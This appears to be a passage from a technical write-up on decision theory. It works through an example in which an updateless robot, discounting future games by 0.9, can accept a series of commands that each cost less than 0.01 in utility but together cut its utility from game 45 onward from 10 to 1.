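Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot earns 1 for each game it wins. An updateless agent scores every decision as seen from the start, so each game from the 45th on counts for less than 0.01. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the robot can be completely wrong about how it will play any one of those games and still satisfy the note's assumption.

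Now suppose the robot wrongly expects to lose them, and each available command forces it to take a quick draw, worth 0.1, in one later game. At the first step it forces a draw in game 45, at the second in game 46, and so on. Each command changes a single choice and lowers utility, as the robot scores it, by less than 0.01. But from game 45 onwards the robot earns 0.1 per game instead of 1, so its utility counted from that point is 1 instead of the 10 it could have earned.
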